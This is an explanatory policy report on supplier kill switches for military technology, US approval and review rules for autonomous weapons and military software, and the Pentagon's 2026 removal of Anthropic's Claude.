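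The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* (October 2026) describes a filing in the US prosecution of a man accused of taking part in the attacks of 7 October 2023. Israel's domestic security service, the Shin Bet, had given the FBI six recordings of his phone calls. It has now told the FBI that it has been unable to reach the originals since September 2025 because Microsoft blocked access to them. This complicates earlier reports that Unit 8200 made extra backups before the cut-off. Perhaps the backups were incomplete or covered different material. Either way, Microsoft's decision seems to have come too late to block much of the surveillance archive, but it did block access to some evidence in a criminal trial.

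### What the user still needs from the supplier

Lawfare, an American site on law and security, draws from the Microsoft affair the lesson that private companies as well as governments may now hold "kill switches". But the strength of such a switch varies a great deal. It depends on whether the user still needs something from the supplier, and on how soon the user could get it elsewhere. A rough formula for the time the user has to do without is

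G = R − W − S

where R is how long it takes to arrange a replacement, W is how much warning the user gets, and S is how long the user can carry on with what it already has. If G is zero or less, the cut-off causes no interruption.

For the Russian troops, S was zero, since a terminal stops as soon as the satellites ignore it. They had three days' warning, from 2 to 5 February, and no comparable network to move to, so G was long. Unit 8200 had 50 days between the first article and Microsoft's announcement. Over a connection of 100 gigabits a second, 8,000 terabytes take

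(8,000 × 10^12 × 8) ÷ (100 × 10^9) = 640,000 seconds

or a little over a week. The actual speed of the connection is not public, but on any similar figure the unit had weeks to spare. And the Afghan fighters could carry on for as long as the missile and its battery lasted, which made S a matter of years.

A supplier can also keep S short without electronics. TWZ mentions reports that the CIA required rebel groups in Syria to film themselves firing their anti-tank missiles before it would hand over more. The missiles had no lock, but the rebels kept to the terms because they wanted the next delivery, and a group that sold its missiles could expect to run out.

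The same reasoning applies to a learned model. If an army sends its questions to a model on the supplier's servers, the supplier can refuse to answer the next one. Once the army has the weights on its own machines, S has no limit, and a supplier without access to those weights can't switch the model off. Anthropic was in this position with the models it had deployed for the Pentagon. Expiring licences are meant to make the army depend on the supplier again.

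### The danger of depending on a supplier

Soldiers have good reason to dislike these controls. A supplier that can switch off a misused weapon can also switch off a properly used one, perhaps in the middle of a battle, and an enemy who breaks into the supplier's system might be able to do the same. Until October 2026 this worry was mostly hypothetical for Ukraine, which had gained the most from the whitelist.

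Ukrainian drones use Starshield, the military version of Starlink. The speed limit that SpaceX introduced in January had not applied to it, but on the night of 13 October drones began to lose their connections without warning. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that connections cut off at 160 km/h on the first day and at 60 to 80 km/h on the second, before the limit rose again on the third. According to The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*, one Ukrainian corps recorded gaps of 10 to 20 seconds at only 110 to 120 km/h. The drones stayed in the air but became hard to control. Slower ones were easier to shoot down, and units cancelled missions.

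It was unclear who had given the order. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that limits on Starshield are "decided by the US military and ultimately POTUS". Administration officials told the news site Axios that the government did not control SpaceX and had ordered nothing. *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026), from the Ukrainian defence outlet Militarnyi, attributes the limits to a White House request, and Meduza cites Western press reports that also point to the administration. Kyiv and Washington were quarrelling at the time over Ukrainian strikes on Russian oil installations. According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump's Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*, President Zelensky had earlier said that his defence ministry had sought American approval to use Starlink over Russian territory. By the end of October Khimich (2026), in *The untold story of Ukraine's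 Starlink crisis*, saw no quick end to the dispute.

The episode is strong evidence for the soldiers' objection. Musk had promised in March 2025 never to disconnect Ukraine, but a drone pilot still lost the picture for 20 seconds. The episode also shows how a supplier can weaken its own power over customers by cutting them off. Meduza advises Ukrainian commanders to look for a replacement, and if they find one, R falls and the next cut-off will matter less. Microsoft has already cut off a customer that then moved its archive, apparently to a competitor.

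Armies already depend on suppliers, and governments have long accepted this when they buy from allies. A jet without spare parts or a gun without shells also stops working, only later. That delay matters because shells in a depot give a government weeks to argue with its supplier or find another, and Ukraine's drone pilots had no such reserve.

A buyer can therefore ask for systems that keep working for a set period after the supplier's last approval. If the Starshield terminals had been able to run for 14 days on their last approval, the limits imposed on 14 October would not have affected them until the 28th, and the two governments could have used that time to find out who had ordered what. The drawback is that a drone with a dangerous fault could also fly for up to 14 days after a recall order. A contract can reduce the problem by naming the official who may give the order and the grounds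 for it, although such a contract is less useful to a small country at war than to a company with good lawyers.

The better reply, at least for a state that recalls its own weapons, is that a foreign company need not hold the power to stop them. The Ukrainians were frightened in October because somebody in another country could make the decision. A defence ministry that issues its own codes or permissions must still keep them available in wartime, as nuclear planners must, but it doesn't have to fear blackmail. The objection remains serious for a country that imports its weapons. Such a country may reasonably prefer a drone that nobody else can switch off, even if that makes the drone harder to recall.

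## How the United States authorises autonomous weapons and military software

The US defence department issues two main kinds of permission for military AI and decides how long each lasts. Senior officials approve certain autonomous weapons before the armed forces develop and field them, and that approval has no end date. Security officials approve software before it runs on military networks, traditionally for up to three years at a time.

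### Which weapons need senior approval

The rules for weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and replaced in January 2023. Under the current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), an autonomous weapon needs senior approval unless its intended use falls under one of these exceptions:

- It defends a base with people in it, or a crewed ship or vehicle, against sudden or massed attacks. An operator must supervise it, and its targets must be objects, not people.
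- It defends uncrewed vehicles or vessels on deployment, under the same two conditions.
- It uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, do not need senior approval. The category is broad enough to include "fire and forget" missiles that find their target after launch, provided that the crew's tactics make it likely that the missile will detect only targets the operator selected.

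These exceptions seem to cover many of the autonomous weapons that American forces have used for decades. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants Congress to regulate military AI, gives as examples the Phalanx, a gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, and the Patriot air-defence system. The group is more worried about machine-learning models, which may fail without warning in conditions they were not trained on.

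The directive does not apply to mines, cyber weapons or anything that is not a weapon. A decision-support system such as Maven therefore needs no approval under the directive, even if a targeting staff relies on it every day.

### Two reviews and a waiver

Three officials review an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. They look mainly at the design and the testing plans. The design must let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and lawyers must have completed a preliminary review.

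A second review comes before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition in place of the one for research. By then the officials need evidence. They must verify, among other things, that:

- testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action
- operators have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off
- engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour
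- someone is monitoring for changes in its surroundings, its data and its use.

All three officials must approve the weapon before it enters service, so it stays out if any of them refuses or does nothing. Once all three have signed, it stays in service unless someone acts to withdraw it.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the standard has become weaker. The 2012 text required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons work as expected, whereas the current text requires "sufficient confidence" that they will. The new wording is arguably more realistic, since no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in battle, but the directive does not define how much confidence is sufficient.

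In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the process. The original directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), did not allow a waiver of the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, though another paragraph still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews. Neither version sets an end date for waivers, so a weapon that skips the reviews because of a crisis could stay in service for years after the crisis ends.

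It is unclear how often officials have used the reviews or the waiver. According to the defence news site Breaking Defense (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or the deputy secretary had waived the review for any that did. At a briefing in January 2023, an official told campaigners that he could not comment on individual weapons.

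### When an approved weapon needs a new review

The approval of an individual weapon does not expire. A weapon that an earlier approval covers needs no further review, however old the approval is. Instead, the directive requires new reviews, before development and again before fielding, when a modified version differs substantially from the approved one in any of five respects:

- its algorithms
- its missions
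- the environments it will operate in
- its targets
- the countermeasures the enemy is likely to use.

A new version needs another review only if it differs enough to fall outside what the officials approved. Suppose the army from the first section arms its 400 drones and lets the model choose targets. If the army has approval to use them in forests and adapts them for the desert, it probably needs a new review. It almost certainly needs one if engineers retrain the model to recognise boats.

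The case is less clear if the enemy changes the look of its vehicles in February. Enemy countermeasures are on the list, but the rule applies to modified versions of a weapon, and the army has not modified anything. The directive requires the armed services to watch for changes in a weapon's surroundings and retest it if necessary, but it does not require them to stop using the weapon while they do so.

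A model that learns in use is harder still. After n updates its weights are

w(n) = w(0) + Δ1 + Δ2 + … + Δn

where w(0) is the set that the officials approved. Because the directive compares a modified weapon with the approved one, a long series of trivial updates could add up to a change that needs a new review. But nobody can tell this from the weights alone, since a small change in them may alter the model's behaviour a great deal and a large one may hardly alter it. Testers would have to run both versions on the same pictures and compare the answers.

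The service that owns a weapon is also responsible for submitting it for review. It may ask a Pentagon working group whether a change is big enough to require a new review, but it doesn't have to, and it has the most to lose from one. Commanders in the field must not use a weapon in ways its approval doesn't cover, which offers some protection, but they too may want to keep the weapon.

The directive's closest equivalent to a recall mechanism is a principle from the Pentagon's AI ethics policy. It requires engineers to build systems so that people can "disengage or deactivate" any that show unintended behaviour. This provides a way to stop a weapon, but it doesn't specify which official must decide to do so or what failure rate would require that decision.

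### The directive's own expiry date

The 2012 directive itself was due to expire on 21 November 2022 unless the Pentagon reissued it, cancelled it or certified it as current within five years. The Department of Defense's *General changes to all standards* prescribes the same clause for the department's policy documents in general, so the date did not reflect any particular worry about autonomous weapons.

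The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) lost its expiry clause in May 2017. The amended copy gives the directive's effective date but no end date. Its summary describes the changes as "administrative" and mentions only updates to titles and references.

Human Rights Watch interprets the 2017 edition as a five-year renewal. It also cites a Pentagon rule that officials should update or cancel every directive within ten years of publication, which gives the same deadline of November 2022. A week before that deadline, the Congressional Research Service (2022) reported that officials planned to release a new version by the end of the year. The new version took effect on 25 January 2023, 65 days after the original expiry date. It formally cancels the 2012 directive, so the Pentagon evidently regarded that directive as still in force.

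The 2023 text has no expiry clause either. Under the ten-year rule the Pentagon should update or cancel it by January 2033, but the rule does not seem strict. In August 2026 the Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, still included a directive from 2009 and two from 2013. One of these covers non-lethal weapons, and Directive 3000.09 relies on it for the exception for jamming and similar methods.

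Even a strict time limit on Directive 3000.09 would not be a sunset on the weapons themselves, because if the directive lapsed, every approved weapon would stay in service and new ones would no longer need senior approval. Its expiry would remove a restriction on weapons, as the end of the balloon ban did.

### The push for speed in 2026

In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum that called for adoption at "wartime speed". It set a goal of putting the newest commercial models into military use within 30 days of public release. It treated slow testing and slow software approvals as obstacles, and created a board with the power to waive non-statutory requirements. It also called for contracts that permit "any lawful use" of a model, a demand that became central to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

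The memorandum did not repeal Directive 3000.09. In the summer, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) still described the senior review as an existing process. But the directive is a departmental policy, so in theory the new board could waive its requirements, as the deputy secretary already can.

In June President Trump also directed the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026). In November Hegseth issued guidance to speed up the approval of weapons that shoot down drones, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

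Fast adoption fits badly with the rule on new reviews. A service that installs a new model in an autonomous weapon whenever a better one comes out changes the weapon's algorithms each time, and may need two senior reviews for every change. The service will be under pressure to judge that the difference is not substantial. Decision-support systems don't raise this issue because the directive never required a review for them.

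### Authorisation to operate

American software approvals have end dates. Before a system runs on a government network, a team checks its security controls, for example whether it encrypts data and records who signs in. An authorising official weighs the remaining risk and signs an authorisation to operate, which traditionally expires within three years. To renew it, the team updates the evidence and the official signs again. The official can attach conditions or refuse, and a system without an authorisation is supposed to stay off the network.

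In practice, systems often keep running after their authorisation expires. Some of the clearest audit evidence comes from a civilian agency with similar rules, the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees. In November 2014 its inspector general reported that 11 of the 21 systems due for authorisation that year were operating without a valid one. The auditors recommended that the agency consider shutting these systems down, but it kept them running. In April 2015 its chief information officer issued a single memorandum extending every authorisation that had expired or was due to expire by September 2016.

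That same spring the agency discovered that intruders had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. The end dates had achieved little, since the agency had neither finished the checks needed for renewal nor switched the systems off. Timely renewals might not have kept the intruders out.

The agency's choice is understandable, because shutting down systems that handle staff records would certainly have caused immediate disruption, while the danger of leaving them on was uncertain. A commander whose targeting software reaches its termination date during an offensive has a much stronger reason to ask for an extension.

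In 2022 the Pentagon also adopted a policy that offers an alternative to the three-year cycle. A team can get a continuous authorisation if it constantly monitors its security controls, can respond to attacks as they happen, and builds its software with approved secure methods. The authorisation has no fixed end date and remains valid as long as the monitoring shows an acceptable risk. Approval therefore no longer lapses if nobody renews it, but continues until someone notices a problem and revokes it.

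Each method has a weakness that the other can partly cover. With a fixed term of T years, a fault that appears at a random moment waits T/2 on average for the next review, or 18 months if T is three. Monitoring can catch many faults within days, but if there is no end date, nobody is obliged to go looking for the rest. Suppose that monitoring catches a share m of faults almost immediately and that the approval also expires every T years. The average wait is then about

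(1 − m) × T/2

With m at 80% and T at three years, the result is 3.6 months. This optimistically assumes that the renewal finds everything the monitoring missed.

Three years is also a long time for software that AI helps to write. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's guidance on AI-assisted development took effect on 8 September. If programmers can rewrite an application in a week, they may replace the approved version long before the termination date.

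The more basic limitation is that an authorisation to operate concerns security. A model can pass because it is secure against intruders, even if it misidentifies tractors as tanks. A government that wanted a sunset clause for targeting software could keep the named official and termination date, and add a test of how well the model works.

### Legal reviews under Article 36

International law requires a separate check. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war with more than 170 parties, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own review, chooses the procedure and need not publish the result. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but reviews weapons under its own rules. Directive 3000.09 requires a legal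 review when a service buys or modifies an autonomous weapon.

Article 36 sets no expiry date for a review and no explicit duty to repeat one, so whether a state must review a modified weapon depends largely on whether the weapon counts as "new". The Red Cross's 2006 guide to weapons reviews takes a broad view, under which a state should review a weapon again if it modifies it. This is hard to dispute when the change affects what the weapon does. For example, if engineers give an anti-tank missile the ability to attack people, the old legal opinion doesn't cover it. But few lawyers would ask for a new review after a spelling correction on the operator's screen.

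Lawyers disagree more about systems that learn in use. Some take the stricter view that a reviewer can approve only predictable behaviour, so a weapon that alters its own behaviour undermines the review it passed. On this view, the state should freeze the system's weights before fielding it, or review the weapon again whenever learning changes how it selects or attacks targets. The Red Cross has made a similar argument.

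Under a more permissive reading, the reviewer can approve learning within set limits. The reviewer might allow a drone to get better at recognising tanks, provided it never adds a new type of target and its error rate stays below 5%. The state would have to conduct a new review only if the drone crossed one of those limits. This seems more practical for software that changes weekly, but it works only if someone keeps measuring the error rate, which Article 36 does not require.

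Other scholars want to change how states carry out reviews. Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders argued in 2023 that reviews can address many of the concerns about autonomous weapons if states adapt their procedures to the technology. Tobias Vestner and Altea Rossi argued in 2021 that states should also review algorithms that only inform military decisions, which would include systems like Maven. These are good proposals, but they would add to a duty that many states do not visibly carry out even for ordinary weapons.

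### The British rules

Britain is a party to the Protocol and reviews new weapons at several stages of procurement. In November 2024 its Ministry of Defence added JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI. It applies to AI throughout defence, including decision-support systems and office software, so it covers much that Directive 3000.09 leaves out.

Each major part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer who is responsible for its AI. Project teams must assess a system's risks and manage them throughout its life, and the riskiest projects need more senior approval. The British rules therefore rely more on named people and repeated risk assessments than on an expiry date for permission. They cover more systems than the American directive. But a system stays in use if the responsible officer is busy or too optimistic.

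### What Congress has done

Congress has so far mostly asked for information. The defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days if it changes Directive 3000.09. The act for 2025 requires regular reports on which lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and fielded. Unless Congress extends the requirement, these reports will end after 2029, even though the weapons will still be in service. The act for 2026 created a committee of senior officials to write policy on advanced AI, and ordered a standard way to assess the models the Pentagon already uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

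The proposals of 2026 go further. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would write the directive's review process into law. It would also require autonomous weapons to:

- let human operators supervise them
- include a way to intervene or end an attack
- have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control
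- keep records of how they selected their targets.

A new database would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It could help with recalls, because officials need evidence of what went wrong to justify taking a weapon out of service. The draft would also forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

Most of this language came from a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted. The draft also included much of Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). His provision is meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff proposed separate design and safety requirements in the *Human Authority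 in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Congress had not passed the final defence bill by early December.

A statute would be harder to get round than a directive, because neither the deputy secretary nor the new board can repeal an act of Congress. But the provisions that the Arms Control Association describes do not make a weapon's approval expire. They also give the Pentagon's operational testing office more work, while the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. After such a cut, the office would struggle to test new weapons properly, let alone retest old ones.

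Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with exceptions for urgent defence. It argues that Congress should act before the weapons enter service, because programmes gain supporters and armed forces come to depend on the weapons they have. By the same reasoning, an expiry date that first takes effect after five years of use will probably lead to a renewal.

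### How a US security law was renewed

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, gives some idea of how often Congress postpones a sunset date. The section made it much easier for the FBI to obtain business records in intelligence investigations. Congress set it to expire on 31 December 2005, then moved the date nine times.

| Renewal | New end date | Changes to the power itself |
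|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | 3 February 2006 | None |
| February 2006 | 10 March 2006 | None |
| March 2006 | 31 December 2009 | More scope for court challenges, and audits |
| December 2009 | 28 February 2010 | None |
| February 2010 | 28 February 2011 | None |
| February 2011 | 27 May 2011 | None |
| May 2011 | 1 June 2015 | None |
| June 2015 | 15 December 2019 | An end to bulk collection |
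| November 2019 | 15 March 2020 | None |

Seven of the nine renewals changed only the expiry date, and six were for a year or less. Short extensions let Congress put off an argument, and they often passed as part of other legislation, as in December 2009, when the renewal was in a bill that funded the Pentagon.

The 2015 renewal was different because the public knew how the government was using the law. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency was using Section 215 to collect the phone records of nearly all Americans. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise this. Supporters could not get a simple extension through the Senate, and the power lapsed on 1 June. The next day Congress restored it in a law that ended bulk collection of phone records.

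The end date mattered in 2015 because the agency's defenders needed a new law and its critics could block it. An earlier end date had passed quietly in 2011, when most of Congress and the public did not know about the programme. Similarly, a committee voting on whether to renew a weapon's authorisation would have little reason to do anything except renew it if the members never saw the test results or accident reports.

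In March 2020 Section 215 lapsed again. The House had passed a renewal a few days earlier, but the Senate did not pass its amended version until May. President Trump then threatened a veto, and the two chambers never agreed on a final bill. The lapse was easier to accept because the agency had already shut down the smaller phone-records programme that replaced the bulk one. Investigators could also keep using the power in cases that began before it lapsed. An army would probably ask for a similar exception for drones already at the front, and if it got one, the sunset would not cover the weapons already in use.

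## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Pete Hegseth ordered the American military to stop using Anthropic's model Claude within six months, after a dispute over the terms on which Anthropic supplied it. No authorisation was about to expire, and neither man complained that the model had failed at its work. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether a government would notice a dangerous fault, but it is probably the best public record of how long a large military takes to remove an AI model it relies on.

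### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, among other uses, but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. While working with Anthropic under those terms, the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

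That autumn, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026, Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring similar wording in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance.

The Pentagon objected to a company adding its own limits to those in the law. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said in court papers that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. An officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company to answer. Michael was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad, and wrote that this made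 him doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. Press reports in the court record connect the questioning with the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the limits reflected what the company knew about its models from training and testing. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not foreseen the surveillance that AI makes possible. He told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude in the operation abroad, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether Anthropic, which trained the model, or the government, which would answer for the result,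 should judge when a lawful use was too risky for the model.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was a necessity. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February.

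### The orders and their deadlines

Trump posted his order at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before Hegseth's deadline passed. He told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, but gave departments that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with it. The government later narrowed this to the use of Anthropic's products on defence contracts. Hegseth also told Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened the company with criminal consequences if it did not help.

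American forces therefore kept using Claude after the ban, including in the war with Iran that began at about the same time. Anthropic argued in court that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by demanding more months of a product it called a security risk. That criticism of the label is fair, but a gradual recall can make sense even when the risk is real, because stopping overnight would have taken a working tool away from analysts during a war.

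Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* reconstructs what followed from a series of Pentagon memos:

| Date in 2026 | Who gave the order | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth | 27 August |
| 6 March | Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer | 2 September |
| 2 April | Davies, in a second memo | 29 September |
| 21 May | The Air Force, passing on Davies's order | As set by Davies |
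| 9 July | The Air Force Research Laboratory, to its contractors | 1 September, after a report by 1 August |

Units that could not manage without Claude could request an exemption, which only Davies could grant. This kept commanders from exempting their own units, but Davies's second memo still gave everyone another 27 days.

The second memo was almost identical to the first, but it no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". A court ruling probably explains the change. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, suspended the February orders and one of the designations that followed. The administration then removed the label and cleared the way for government employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. But Lin's ruling expressly left the Pentagon free to change suppliers.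 A department can stop using a product for almost any lawful reason, so Davies could order the removal again a week later without calling Anthropic dangerous. The government needed firmer legal grounds to extend the ban to contractors. It still had a designation under a second law, and on 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend that designation.

The dates also show how little of a six-month deadline may reach the people who do the work. Of the 180 days in the April memo, the Air Force used 49 to issue an order of less than one page. Its research laboratory took another 49 days to send its notice of 9 July, and kept the last 28 days for paperwork. If a deadline is D days away, the levels of command take d1, d2 and so on to pass the order down, and someone reserves b days at the end, the technicians have

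D − (d1 + d2 + …) − b

or in this case 180 − (49 + 49) − 28 = 54 days. They had only 23 days to find and report every use. Some contractors had apparently heard sooner, because the notice told those who had already replied to ignore it. Still, if each level had drafted its order in advance, most of the 98 days that the Air Force and its laboratory spent could have gone to the removal itself.

### What took the time

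Many civilian agencies stopped using Claude within days. On the day of Trump's order, the General Services Administration, which offers AI models to other agencies, suspended Anthropic's models, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access. Treasury staff lost Claude by the end of the following week. The Department of Homeland Security told its technicians to block Anthropic's tools at the firewall. Agencies whose staff used Claude through a website or a shared platform only had to deactivate it.

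The Pentagon had a harder task because companies had built Claude into other software. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir runs for the Pentagon and which used Claude to sort and analyse intelligence. In February, Hegseth had spoken of many other vendors. But in September, Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Other companies sold comparable models, but the military had not installed them where it was using Claude.

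The Pentagon first had to find every use of Claude. Software companies often subcontract to each other, so a customer may not know that a program relies on Anthropic. For example, a contractor might sell the Air Force a maintenance planner that sends foreign manuals to a translation company, and only the translation company would know that it uses Claude. In its notice, the laboratory asked contractors to search their systems and report through an online form, so its inventory depended on what each company knew and was willing to admit.

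Some contractors had also used Claude to create products that did not contain it. The laboratory's order covered products and services "provided by Anthropic", which seems to exclude a program that Claude had helped to write. A recall for political or contractual reasons need not cover such programs, but if a model were recalled for a fault, such as writing insecure code, investigators would need to trace them too.

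The Pentagon also had to approve replacements for its classified networks. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that generals and combatant commanders were calling small AI companies in early April. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that on 8 June, more than three months after the ban, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified systems. Some of this work is hard to rush. For example, before the Pentagon used a new version of Claude, its testers and the cloud companies checked the model's security, gave it prompts that resembled real work, and compared its answers with those of other models and of people. A replacement needs similar checks, and the system around it needs an authorisation to operate.

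Staff then had to learn the new tools. Prompts that work well with one model may work badly with another, so a team that has spent a year refining its prompts has to retest them. In July a Pentagon task force was teaching Pacific Fleet sailors to build AI agents, but this was part of the general introduction of GenAI.mil and would probably have happened without the ban.

It is hard to tell whether the change left the military with worse tools, or how much worse. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the replacement had had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both had reason to describe the change favorably, since Michael had defended the ban and Sankar's company runs Maven.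 An unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer equalled four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the missing features of GenAI.mil, which could not build agents or work inside an inbox, so this is not a fair comparison of the models.

Contractors bore some of the cost. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members had lost contracts and had to re-engineer products they sold to the government. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Anthropic estimated that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the full ban stood, though it made that estimate while asking a court for relief.

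### When the removal ended

On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He did not say whether he was counting programs, users or something else, and 90 per cent of each could be a very different amount of work, particularly if one program is Maven. According to the South Korean news site iNews24 (2026), the BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products.

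By then, the removal had taken 220 days from Hegseth's announcement, about a fifth longer than the 181 he had allowed for what he called "a seamless transition". *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026), a report in the Spanish newspaper Qué!, puts the delay at more than a month, whereas iNews24 puts it at about two months. The dates support the Spanish figure, since 5 October is 39 days after 27 August. The Pentagon was at most six days late for the final deadline of 29 September, and it may have finished before the BBC's report.

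Accounts differ on when Claude left Maven. Michael said in September that the Pentagon had moved all of its Maven and Palantir work "months ago", which would mean July at the latest. iNews24 attributes the overall delay to Claude's presence in several systems, including Maven, which suggests a later date. Sankar's statement that Claude had "already been replaced" fits either date. Michael was the official best placed to know, and nothing in the other accounts directly contradicts him. If he is right, the Pentagon replaced Claude first in its most prominent system and spent the rest of the summer on less visible ones. But many classified systems still had no approved replacements in early June, so the move can hardly have been finished much before then.

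No outside inspector confirmed any of this. The public evidence consists of statements by officials and suppliers, and the contractors reported on themselves. It is also unclear how far the ban reached. In April, while other parts of the Pentagon were removing Claude, news reports in the court record indicated that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Lin cited this as a reason to doubt that the government regarded Anthropic as a saboteur. It also matters for assessing a recall, because the Pentagon could stop using Claude in the systems it listed without having stopped using Anthropic's models altogether.

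### Whether Anthropic could have switched Claude off

Michael set out the Pentagon's security case in a four-page memo of 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could get worse as the company fed it new data. If he was right, the Pentagon would have been in the same position as the Israeli unit that lost services running on Microsoft's servers.

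The evidence before the district court contradicted this. Anthropic's part in the deployment ended once it supplied the model to the Pentagon or a contractor. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model, or see what users typed into it. A deployed model was static, so it could not drift as Michael feared. To change its behaviour, Anthropic had to train a new model, which the cloud companies and the Pentagon would test before anyone used it. Claude Gov contained a tool that scored the risk of users' requests, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the tool could not block an answer.

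The court also found that the two disputed limits were purely contractual. If the Pentagon had broken them, Anthropic would have had no technical means of enforcing them and might never have found out. This weakens the Pentagon's claim that the limits gave the company a veto over operations. It also weakens any claim that they protected the public securely, because they relied on the Pentagon to keep its word.

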